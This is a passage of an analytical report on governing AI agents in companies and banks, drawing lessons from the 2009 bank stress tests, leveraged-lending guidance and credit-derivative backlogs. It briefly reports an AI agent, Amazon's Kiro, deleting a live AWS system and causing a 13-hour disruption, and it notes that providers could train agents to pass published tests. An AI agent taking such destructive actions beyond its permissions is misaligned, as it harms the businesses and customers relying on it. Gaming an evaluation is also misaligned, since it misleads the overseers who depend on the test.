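Rules do seem to slow companies down. OneTrust, which sells governance software, commissioned a survey of 1,200 decision-makers in June and July 2026. EconoTimes reports that 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. One project is a low bar, but the result suggests that many policies have some effect. A third had also seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools took too long to arrive, so a slow process can leave some of the risk unmonitored. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 45% ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as fast as possible.

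Companies can deploy more agents while becoming more careful about what each one may do alone. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

Many organisations have not been careful enough with AI agents. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics. In it, 41% said their organisation let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. So at least 35% let agents make or approve such decisions without having all of these controls.

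EY also links such controls with savings, and a KPMG survey found better results at companies that built governance into their everyday work. The survey did not establish that governance caused those results, since well-run companies may have both better governance and better results. If controls do raise profits, a company should adopt them even if its rivals don't, so there would be no prisoner's dilemma.

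### Commonwealth Bank reverses its job cuts

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, had to undo part of an AI rollout in 2025. In July it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot for customer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

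In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It admitted it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided it no longer needed the jobs. The affected staff could keep their roles, move to other jobs in the bank or leave.

The bank did not publish the cost of the reversal, but the lost savings were probably small and probably mattered less than the public embarrassment. If each job cost A$100,000 a year, keeping all 45 would cost A$4.5 million a year, and the bank earns about A$10 billion a year in profit.

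The bank did not publicly blame competitors for the decision. It overestimated how much work the bot had removed, a mistake that a company without rivals could also make. The correction came partly from outside the bank, because the union challenged its figures and could take them to a tribunal. When a bank's agent makes bad decisions about customers, they may have nobody who can do the same for them.

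The bank could reverse course cheaply because the dispute came within weeks, while the staff were still available. If it had discovered the error a year later, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while customers waited on the phone.

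## Disclosure: bank stress tests and company reports on AI

The union could dispute Commonwealth Bank's claims about its voice bot because union members were answering the phones. Investors, customers and rivals rarely know that much about a company's AI. If companies had to publish more, investors could sell the shares of those taking hidden risks, and customers could go elsewhere. Cautious companies could also prove their caution instead of just claiming it. Countrywide told investors it had avoided its competitors' excesses when it had not, and a lender that had avoided them could only make the same claim.

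Public disclosure has changed companies' behaviour before. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*, and AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit exposed those gaps. The 2009 US bank stress test is useful for measuring how investors use such information, because share prices moved within days.

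### The 2009 stress test

In early 2009 investors knew that American banks faced more losses, but not how large each bank's would be. That February the government announced that the 19 largest banking groups would take the same test. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) reports that each bank estimated its losses and income for the next two years in two scenarios. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and house prices fell another 22%. Supervisors challenged the banks' estimates, asked for additional confidential data and produced their own final figures.

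Supervisors usually keep the results of bank examinations secret, but in 2009 they published the results of the bank stress tests, hoping to reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) gave each bank's estimated losses on eight categories of loans and investments, the income and reserves available to absorb them, and the extra capital the bank needed.

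The main requirement was that a bank's common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, would still be at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of common equity. If it loses $80 billion in the harsher scenario and earns $40 billion, it has $20 billion of common equity left. It needs 4% of $1,000 billion, or $40 billion, so its shortfall is $20 billion, ignoring tax.

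Ten of the 19 banks had a shortfall:

| Bank | Shortfall ($ billion) | Share of the bank's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 33.9 | 1.46% |
| Wells Fargo | 13.7 | 1.07% |
| GMAC | 11.5 | 6.41% |
| Citigroup | 5.5 | 0.30% |
| Regions Financial | 2.5 | 1.76% |
| SunTrust | 2.2 | 1.23% |
| KeyCorp | 1.8 | 1.84% |
| Morgan Stanley | 1.8 | 0.29% |
| Fifth Third | 1.1 | 0.92% |
| PNC | 0.6 | 0.21% |

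The total was $74.6 billion. It would have been $185 billion based on the banks' figures for the end of 2008, but several had since sold assets, restructured their capital or earned more than the test assumed. Citigroup accounted for most of the difference. Its shortfall fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, partly because it offered to exchange preferred shares for common ones.

Lehman left its fastest-growing investments out of its own stress tests. A bank could not easily do that in the 2009 tests, because supervisors set the scenarios, checked each bank's results and could compare them with those of 18 other banks.

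### How investors reacted

Peristiani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the banks' share prices with those predicted from movements in a financial share index. They looked at three-day periods around four events and left out GMAC, which had no publicly traded shares.

The announcement of the test had little consistent effect. The largest reaction came between 23 and 25 February, more than two months before the results. The Treasury set out the terms on which it would provide capital to banks that could not raise it privately, and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, signalled to Congress that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks. Shares in the banks later found to have a capital shortfall rose by an average of 25% more than predicted, against 2% for the other banks. When the results came out in May, shares in the two groups rose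 by 13% and 3% more than predicted.

So investors had largely worked out which banks were short of capital before supervisors told them, but they knew less about the amounts. Forecasts of the total shortfall had ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion. This uncertainty helps explain why an official finding that a bank lacked capital could raise its share price, if the shortfall was smaller than they expected. After adjusting for the shortfall that investors expected at each bank, Peristiani and colleagues found that a shortfall larger by 1% of a bank's assets went with a return about one percentage point lower.

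That estimate rests on only 18 banks and an indirect measure of expectations, the share price movements in February. Not every later study found that the results moved share prices. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011), a plain-language account of the research, concluded that the test quelled the panic, if one accepts that the panic was fundamentally about inadequate information.

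The promise of capital probably mattered at least as much as the figures, because it let a bank admit to a shortfall without investors assuming it would collapse. The annual cost of insuring the debt of banks with shortfalls also fell in February, by roughly 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other banks. Lenders had little reason to care how far new shares would dilute existing shareholders, so some of their relief probably came from Bernanke's remarks on nationalisation.

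The bank stress test is good evidence that investors use comparable figures. But the banks had already taken their risks by then, so it does not show that publishing such figures in 2005 would have stopped lenders from matching each other's terms. Companies deploying AI agents have no common test and no public promise of help. But a company that reveals a badly tested agent has a cheaper remedy than Bank of America had, because it can take away the agent's permissions until it finishes the tests.

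### AI risk in annual reports

Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, in filings with the SEC. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). An earlier count by the Conference Board, a business research group, put the 2025 figure at 72%. Fortune (2025) reported that this count included robotics and automation in its definition of AI.

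Smaller companies are less likely to mention AI risk in their filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that 43% of US public companies mentioned AI risk for 2024, up from 4% for 2020. More than a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, so many of these warnings are probably about what AI might do to the company's market rather than about systems the company runs.

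Few companies give specific warnings about AI risk. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI risk, but only 4.3% explained how the harm could arise and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. For example, a company's statement that it had set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act would qualify, but a warning that AI regulation may affect the company would not.

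Companies were more specific about AI adoption than about AI risk. About 34% of the reports that described adoption did so in this kind of detail, compared with 10% of those that mentioned risk. Only four reports in the collection described harm that AI had caused. The percentages are approximate because a single person labelled the passages that Jaworski and Sutton used to check the language model, but the gap between adoption and risk is large.

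Investors also learn little about who oversees AI. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, reviewed more than 3,000 US companies and found only 245 that disclosed any board oversight of AI (Morrison 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*).

### Failures that companies keep private

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Companies that had only deployed the AI system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had only provided it. Amazon had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 8 of its 150 incidents.

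Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But Allmendinger and colleagues counted even a general warning as disclosure if it covered the right type of risk. They also took their incidents from databases that rely on news coverage and so miss failures that journalists never hear about. Amazon's Kiro disruption, for example, became public only because employees spoke to the *Financial Times* two months later.

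Leaving an incident out of a filing is often legal, because companies judge whether a risk is material by comparing it with the size of the whole business. If an agent misdirected $30 million at a bank with an annual profit of $50 billion, the loss would be 0.06% of that profit. Investors could reasonably ignore it, but another bank about to deploy the same agent would want to know about it.

The SEC has acted mainly against exaggerated claims about AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that its former chair, Gary Gensler, repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or overstating their use of AI, and that several companies paid fines for false or misleading statements. The SEC also told companies to support their claims with evidence and to describe risks specific to their own business. Such enforcement can remove some of the pressure that exaggerated claims put on rivals. But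 the SEC has declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI, so a company can truthfully announce an agent without publishing how it tested it.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, but not to the public. An authority that receives several similar reports may spot a fault that affects many companies, but investors and customers can't use the reports to tell careful companies from careless ones. An agent that only maintains a company's own software would probably not count as high-risk, so the authorities might never learn of a disruption like Amazon's either.

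### When disclosure adds to the pressure

When companies publicise the AI agents they adopt but not the ones that fail, a company that reads about its rivals will think it is further behind than it is. Disclosing more adoptions without also disclosing failures would make this worse.

Even accurate information about rivals can increase the pressure to take risks. Countrywide and Citigroup could see how loosely their rivals were lending, and followed them. A company that learned that half its rivals had skipped their AI reviews might well skip its own. Disclosure reassures companies only if enough of their rivals are being careful. Otherwise, it helps only if investors or customers penalise the careless ones.

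But more detail can correct a misleading announcement. In the earlier example of two banks, a rival's announcement reduced the chance that the rival was still waiting from 75% to 60%, too low for the other bank to wait. Suppose banks also had to report whether their agents could act without human approval, and one in ten of those that had deployed such agents managed to hide it. If a rival announced an AI project but reported no such agents, the chance that it was waiting would be 0.375 ÷ 0.4, or about 94%, high enough for the other bank to wait too.

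### Which facts would help

Outsiders would learn much more from three kinds of figures than from a general warning or an adoption rate. Each would also have exposed a problem in one of the earlier cases.

| Subject | What a company could publish | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Test coverage | The share of the actions an agent may take that the company tested before launch | Lehman's stress tests, which omitted commercial property |
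| Incidents | Failures per 10,000 tasks, the harm caused and the time taken to notice | Amazon's 13-hour disruption |
| Overrides | The share of launches that skipped a required review, and who allowed it | Lehman's buyout loans above its own cap |

Overrides matter most for judging whether a company has exceeded its own risk tolerance, because they show when it departed from limits it chose itself. Companies would need to report them alongside the total number of launches. A report that 2 of 80 launches had skipped review would distinguish occasional lapses from a habit, which EY's survey could not do. Companies could still improve the figure by weakening their rules, so they would also have to publish any changes to them.

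Incident counts can also mislead because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more failures than one that hardly looks. If investors punished every reported failure, companies would have an incentive to monitor less. Outside auditors would have to check how each company finds incidents, much as supervisors checked the banks' loss estimates in 2009.

### Liability, trade secrets and boilerplate

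Companies have reason to fear that lawyers will use a frank report against them. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) warns that the growing number of AI statements in filings could lead to lawsuits, and Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may choose to be vague for this reason. But vagueness is also risky because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already caused harm. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 for misleading investors about the risk that others would misuse its users' data. A law could make it safer to be frank by barring the use of an incident report as an admission of fault, while still letting injured customers sue over the failure itself.

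Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing figures like these, because a company can disclose the share of launches that skipped review without revealing how its agents work. Details of a security flaw are more sensitive, and a company could withhold them until it has fixed the flaw.

The case for keeping the tests themselves partly secret is stronger. The Federal Reserve publishes the results of its stress tests, but as of 2013 it did not publish its models in full. Bernanke (2013) explained in *Stress Testing Banks* that if it did, banks might drop their own models and adopt the Federal Reserve's, creating a "model monoculture" in which they all had the same blind spots. If an authority published every question in a test of AI agents, providers could also train their agents to pass it, much as the builders of mortgage CDOs used the rating agencies' software to secure good ratings.

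Boilerplate is the hardest problem, because a badly designed rule can produce more of it. Studies cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' cybersecurity warnings once helped predict which companies would suffer breaches. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. Asking for more warnings about AI could have the same effect. Companies can't use standard wording in place of a number, provided the rule defines what to count.

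For financial years starting from January 2026, boards of British companies that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether the company's material internal controls worked effectively. The requirement is not specific to AI, but a board that knew its company had repeatedly skipped AI reviews would find it harder to declare that those controls had worked.

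## Supervision: the US limits on buyout lending and rules for AI agents

Disclosure relies on investors and customers to punish a careless company. A supervisor is a public authority that examines individual firms and can order them to change their practices. It can punish a careless company directly and act on information the company keeps private. Citigroup's chief executive wanted officials to use that power over buyout lending in 2007, and they did so almost six years later.

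### What the 2013 guidance asked of banks

In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which all supervise banks, issued joint guidance on leveraged lending. The *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), published in the Federal Register, describes the kind of market that had worried Prince. Many loans had no meaningful covenants, some borrowers could pay interest with more debt, and banks had promised to make large amounts of risky loans when buyers lost interest in them.

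The best-known test compares a company's total debt with its EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of the cash the business produces. The agencies wrote that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". They also wanted to know whether, within five to seven years, a borrower could repay either all its senior secured debt, which has first claim on its assets, or at least half its total debt.

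A company can fail one test and pass the other. Suppose it has EBITDA of $100 million and debt of $650 million, or 6.5 times EBITDA. If it has $50 million a year left after interest, tax and investment, it can repay $350 million in seven years, which is more than half of the debt. If it has only $40 million a year left, it can repay $280 million, or 43%.

The agencies also expected banks to limit the loans they had promised but not yet sold, run stress tests on them, and have a policy for "hung" deals that they could not sell within about 90 days. Each bank's board was supposed to approve how much of this lending the bank was willing to do, and managers were to track exceptions. These expectations addressed real failures at Lehman, which had made about 30 commitments above its own cap and left promised buyout loans out of its stress tests.

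### Why banks at first changed little

*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) reports that the guidance affected lending only after supervisors clarified it. The original wording helps explain the delay. The agencies stated that the guidance was "not being adopted as a rule", and they let each bank write its own definition of a leveraged loan. After some commenters called the draft's repayment test a restrictive "bright line", the agencies also softened it to an example of what supervisors commonly assume when they rate loans.

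A bank that treated debt of six times earnings as a real limit on buyout loans could therefore expect a rival to interpret the same guidance more loosely. This gave the bank little reason to hold back, as in a stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too.

On 7 November 2014 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC published *FAQs for Implementing March 2013 Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2014), with answers to 26 questions about the guidance. They wrote that the figure of six times earnings was not a bright line, though loans above it might get extra scrutiny. But they were much clearer about what they would criticise. Examiners rate each loan, and one with significant weaknesses is "non-pass". The agencies disclosed that they had criticised banks for making leveraged loans that were non-pass from the start. Every part of a loan had to pass, including the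 parts a bank meant to sell.

The answers also closed several loopholes in the guidance, which applied to loans that a bank arranged solely for other lenders to hold, loans made by a bank's non-bank subsidiaries, and loans that an American bank booked abroad. Examiners would also object to loan documents that raised a borrower's earnings figure without good reason. If a company with EBITDA of $100 million and debt of $700 million counts $20 million of hoped-for savings as earnings, its debt falls from 7 times earnings to 5.8 times, even though it still owes $700 million.

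To check compliance, examiners read banks' policies and tested individual loans, mostly during their regular review of large loans shared by several lenders. They could also review many banks together, which gave a cautious bank more reason to expect that its rivals would be treated the same way.

The loan industry's trade association wrote that "some publicized punishments" in 2014 made bankers realise they should probably conform more strictly (LSTA, 2018). The punishments and the clarification came in the same year, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Either way, banks responded more to the prospect of enforcement than to the original guidance.

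### Where the lending went

Kim and colleagues found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, while nonbanks (lenders that don't take deposits, such as private credit funds) took on more of the business. If buyout firms had wanted fewer loans, nonbank lending would probably have fallen too, so this pattern suggests that supervision caused the change. It is also the best evidence that a shared limit can restrain banks that would not have stopped on their own.

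The study did not find that nonbanks lent on looser terms than banks. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for their growing leveraged lending. Banks may therefore have taken back some of the risk they shed when they cut their own leveraged lending.

Buyout risk that returned to banks through their loans to funds would have come back in a safer form. Suppose a fund lends $100 million to companies in buyouts, with $60 million borrowed from a bank and $40 million from its own investors. The investors absorb the first $40 million of losses, so the bank is much better protected than if it had made the loans itself. However, the bank knows less about the companies, and it could still lose money in a downturn that ruins many of them at once. The agencies had partly foreseen this, and in 2014 told banks to count loans to certain funds that held leveraged loans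 as indirect exposure to those loans.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade, as Volkova (2026) reports in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*. Information about that market is limited, so by pushing loans out of banks, supervisors may have made some of the risk harder to see.

A limit on every bank does not remove Prince's fear of losing his bankers to rivals if nonbanks can still hire them. In the two-firm game, an enforced limit raises each firm's payoff from 7 to 10. If lenders not covered by the limit then take business worth more than 3 from each firm, both firms are worse off than they were in the race and have reason to want the limit removed.

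### How the guidance came undone

In early 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked whether the guidance was legally a rule. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO Issues Opinions on Applicability of Congressional Review Act to Two Guidance Documents* (2017) explains that the Congressional Review Act defines "rule" broadly enough to include some guidance, and that agencies must send rules to Congress before they take effect. The three agencies had not sent this guidance to Congress.

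The opinion did not cancel the guidance, but later gave officials a reason to withdraw it. Congress could have cancelled the guidance by passing a resolution of disapproval, which would also have barred the agencies from issuing anything substantially the same.

The OCC and the FDIC withdrew from the interagency leveraged lending guidance on 5 December 2025. In a joint statement, they called it "overly restrictive" and said it had pushed leveraged lending to nonbanks (OCC and FDIC, 2025). They added that it had applied to some loans it was never meant to cover, and that the agencies had never submitted it to Congress. The Federal Reserve had not yet rescinded the guidance when the law firm White & Case wrote *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

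The growth of nonbank lending is a weaker reason to withdraw the limits than it appears. The limits partly succeeded if they were meant to protect banks and insured deposits, because risky loans moved to funds whose investors take the first losses. If they were meant to curb risky lending everywhere, the shift is as much a reason to extend them to nonbanks as to lift them for banks, although bank supervisors lacked the authority to extend them.

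Banks now have eight general principles to follow. Each bank decides what counts as a leveraged loan and should have "a clearly defined risk appetite". Lehman also had a defined risk appetite, and repeatedly raised it. Examiners will still review banks' loans, but a bank that wants to limit its risk can no longer expect its rivals to respect a common figure.

The guidance was easy to undo because it was not a binding regulation, even though the agencies had published a draft in March 2012, taken comments and spent a year on revisions. A binding regulation would have taken longer to make, but an agency would generally have had to consult the public again before repealing it.

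### American supervision of banks' AI agents

American bank supervisors had demanding guidance on model risk, but they have since excluded AI agents from it. From 2011, the guidance called for people who hadn't developed a model to check it before its first use. If they found serious flaws, the bank was supposed to tightly limit the model's use or not use it at all. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a passage quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). A bank therefore has more specific guidance for a conventional model that scores loan applicants than for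 an agent that acts on the scores.

The agencies also narrowed the grounds for criticising a bank. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law. That makes it harder for them to step in before an untested system does harm. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue and escalate, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The history of buyout lending supports that request, since banks cut back only when they had reason to expect criticism of particular loans.

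Agents remained subject to supervision even though the guidance left them out. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still had to deal with the risks. By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had suitable tools.

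State regulators have gone further. In September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, but the OCC supervises the main banks of JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. State attorneys general also warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system, and wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

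The OCC has since given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. OCC (2026) lists 16 components, including testing, human control, supplier risk and independent challenge, and sorts AI systems and agents into tiers by risk. The framework therefore covers agents, which had been excluded in April. But the OCC describes the tiers and controls as illustrative, so their effect depends heavily on how firmly examiners apply them. Regulators seem to have become more worried. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that they had stepped up efforts to contain AI risks at banks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

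### Britain and Singapore

British regulators rely heavily on holding individual managers responsible. Financial firms must assign their main activities to named senior managers, and regulators can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620. He had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready for a computer migration in 2018, which went wrong and locked many customers out of their accounts. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who approves an untested agent could face a similar penalty. Without that threat, managers may expect little blame for a failure that their rivals share.

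Since May 2024 the Bank of England has also expected certain banks to test their models, including AI models, and have independent staff validate them. This expectation applies only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, has no separate testing requirement for AI. It applies its general rules and offers a voluntary scheme in which firms can test AI with its support.

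Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that personal responsibility will be enough. Managers can control a risk only if they can foresee it, but an agent chooses its own way of reaching a goal, and its developer may not disclose the flaws it knows about. An agent's tolerance for particular risks may also differ from that of the firm using it, so a bank could exceed its own risk tolerance by renting the wrong agent, even without pressure from competitors. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance acknowledged a "potential gap" in regulators' ability to identify who is responsible for decisions made through AI.

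Reed and colleagues conclude that supervisors who look back at what went wrong will not manage these risks effectively, and that regulation should also cover the suppliers. Microsoft, one of the suppliers it might cover, helped fund their research. British law already lets the Treasury designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, and financial regulators can then oversee them directly.

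In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on proposed guidelines that explicitly cover AI agents. Financial institutions would list their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do, and test them before deployment in proportion to the risk. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but it can worsen MAS's assessment of a firm.

Besides marking a firm down, MAS can restrict what it does. After repeated failures of digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS barred it from making non-essential changes to its computer systems for six months from November 2023. Amazon chose to slow its own engineers for 90 days after its outages, but a supervisor can impose such a pause on a bank that would rather carry on, and can decide when it ends.

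| Authority | Testing before deployment | Who checks | If a firm falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, 2011 guidance (replaced) | Expected for models | Independent staff at the bank, then examiners | Examiners could criticise the bank and escalate |
| US agencies, 2026 guidance | No specific expectation for agents | Examiners, under general safety principles | Criticism if poor controls are linked to unsafe practices or lawbreaking |
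| OCC, 2026 framework | Testing is one of 16 components | Auditors and other independent staff at the bank, then examiners | The OCC's general powers over banks |
| Bank of England | Expected for models at the banks covered | Independent staff at the bank, then supervisors | Fines or restrictions on the bank, and penalties for managers |
| FCA | No separate requirement for AI | The firm, under named managers | Fines or restrictions on the firm, and penalties for managers |
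| MAS, 2025 proposal | Yes, in proportion to risk | The institution, then MAS | A worse risk assessment, or restrictions under other powers |

None of these authorities routinely tests agents before banks deploy them. Each bank mostly sets and marks its own test, unlike in the 2009 stress test, so a supervisor may not learn that one bank's test is much easier than another's.

### Companies without a supervisor

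Most companies that deploy agents outside finance have no comparable supervisor. When Kiro deleted a live AWS system, no examiner was responsible for requesting Amazon's internal report or ordering the company to enforce a second approval. Other authorities cover particular harms, such as misuse of personal data, but they rarely examine how a company tests its software.

Some industries do require approval in advance. Reed and colleagues point out that rules for machines such as self-driving vehicles tend to focus on testing and certification before use. Testing and certifying a general-purpose agent is harder, because one company may use it to order stock and another to rewrite its payroll software. A certificate would have to cover a specific use and set of permissions.

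Companies without a supervisor may still fear being sued. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few companies used generative AI in 2021, so any growth since then would be large in percentage terms. The report also found large gaps in standard insurance policies. A company could therefore have to pay for a failure itself, which would give it more reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and only if the injured person can work out that an agent caused it.

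The gap in coverage could also repeat what happened with buyout loans. If examiners discourage banks from letting agents move customers' money without approval, a technology company with no examiner may offer the service instead. Customers would then face the same or greater risk with a company that supervisors know less about.

### Objections to common rules

Rules can arrive too late. More than seven years passed between Prince's request in June 2007 and the clarification that changed how banks lent. Kiro caused its 13-hour disruption only five months after Amazon launched it. Federal agencies left agents out of their 2026 guidance for a similar reason. A rule prescribing how to test 2025 models would probably already be out of date.

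Rules about what an agent may do should last longer than rules about how it works, because they don't depend on which model the agent runs on. A supervisor could require a person to approve any irreversible action, cap the payments an agent can make alone, or require the bank to record every skipped review. Supervisors would still need to revise these rules as agents improved, since a payment cap that makes sense for an unreliable agent could be too low for a very reliable one.

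Caution can also keep people from using tools that would help them. The OCC's framework notes that AI and agents can help banks serve customers faster and defend against cyber threats, so a slow approval process has risks of its own. Suppose an agent would save a bank $2 million a month and full testing takes three months, so waiting costs $6 million. If the agent drafts letters and has a 5% chance of a failure costing $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million and full testing is not worth the wait. If the agent moves money and has a 5% chance of a failure costing $300 million, the expected loss is $15 million. Tests that prevent four-fifths of that loss save $12 million, twice what the delay costs.

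This is a good argument for risk tiers, which both the OCC and the state regulators have adopted. It is a weaker argument for leaving the choice to each bank, because a bank may ignore losses to its customers and other banks.

Supervisors should take most seriously the objection that a shared method can make firms fail together. Before 2008, risk controls that required the standard formula discouraged traders from using better ones. Suppose ten banks use agents built on the same flawed model, and each bank's test has a 10% chance of missing the flaw. If the tests are independent, an average of one bank will miss it, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If a supervisor makes all ten use the same test, the average is still one bank, but there is a 10% chance that every bank misses the flaw and a 90% chance that none does.

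For the financial system as a whole, ten failures on the same morning are much worse than ten spread over several years. Different tests also make it likely that at least one bank finds the flaw and can warn the supervisor, who can warn the rest. Supervisors can keep that advantage by setting common limits on what agents may do while letting banks test them in different ways. They would also need to compare the tests, because otherwise a bank under pressure to deploy could choose the easiest one.

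## Coordination among competitors: from derivatives paperwork to AI testing

Supervisors can also help competitors solve a problem together, instead of imposing a limit on each one. The New York Fed did this in 2005, when the biggest dealers in credit derivatives had fallen far behind on their paperwork.

A credit derivative transfers the risk that a borrower will default. In the most common kind, the credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. After each trade, the two sides are supposed to confirm that they recorded the same terms. Many firms still did this by fax as trading grew. GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007) reports that large firms averaged 644 trades a week in 2004 and 1,450 in 2005. By the end of September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they made in a month, and 97,650 of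 these were over 30 days old. If the two sides had recorded different terms, they could fail to notice until the borrower defaulted.

### A rule that dealers were afraid to enforce

Competition made the backlog worse. A hedge fund that wanted to leave a contract early could pay the dealer a termination fee, but it was cheaper to transfer its side of the contract to someone else. The standard contract required the dealer's written consent, but many funds didn't ask for it. Dealers accepted the transfers afterwards because they feared losing business to rivals that didn't insist on consent. A dealer might discover a transfer only when a premium arrived from an unfamiliar firm, sometimes 90 days later or more. Transfers made up 13% of trades but 40% of the confirmations more than 30 days old.

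The industry's trade association had been trying to fix this since 2002, and British regulators wrote to dealers about the backlog in February 2005. That September the New York Fed brought together the 14 dealers and their supervisors from several countries. The Major Dealers (2005) set out plans for common measures of progress and dates for reducing the backlog in a letter to the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner.

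| Date | Target reduction | Trades unconfirmed for over 30 days | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | – | 97,650 | – |
| January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| October 2006 | – | 5,558 | 94% |

Dealers sent monthly figures to Markit, a data company, which gave regulators the combined totals. Each dealer also had its own target, and the New York Fed reported that all 14 had met their January targets. The totals alone could not have shown that every dealer had made progress. If all 14 had started with equal backlogs and one had done nothing, the others could still have produced January's 54% reduction by cutting theirs by 58%.

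To clear old trades, staff from two dealers would sit in a room and compare records until nearly everything matched. To stop new ones piling up, dealers raised the share of trades they confirmed electronically from 46% to 85% in 13 months. They also signed an agreement, which their clients joined, not to transfer contracts without consent. Some clients hesitated because they expected slow answers, so the dealers promised to reply within two hours. The agreement was easy to police because most transferred contracts ended up with another dealer. If that dealer let a client skip the request for consent, the original dealer would find out.

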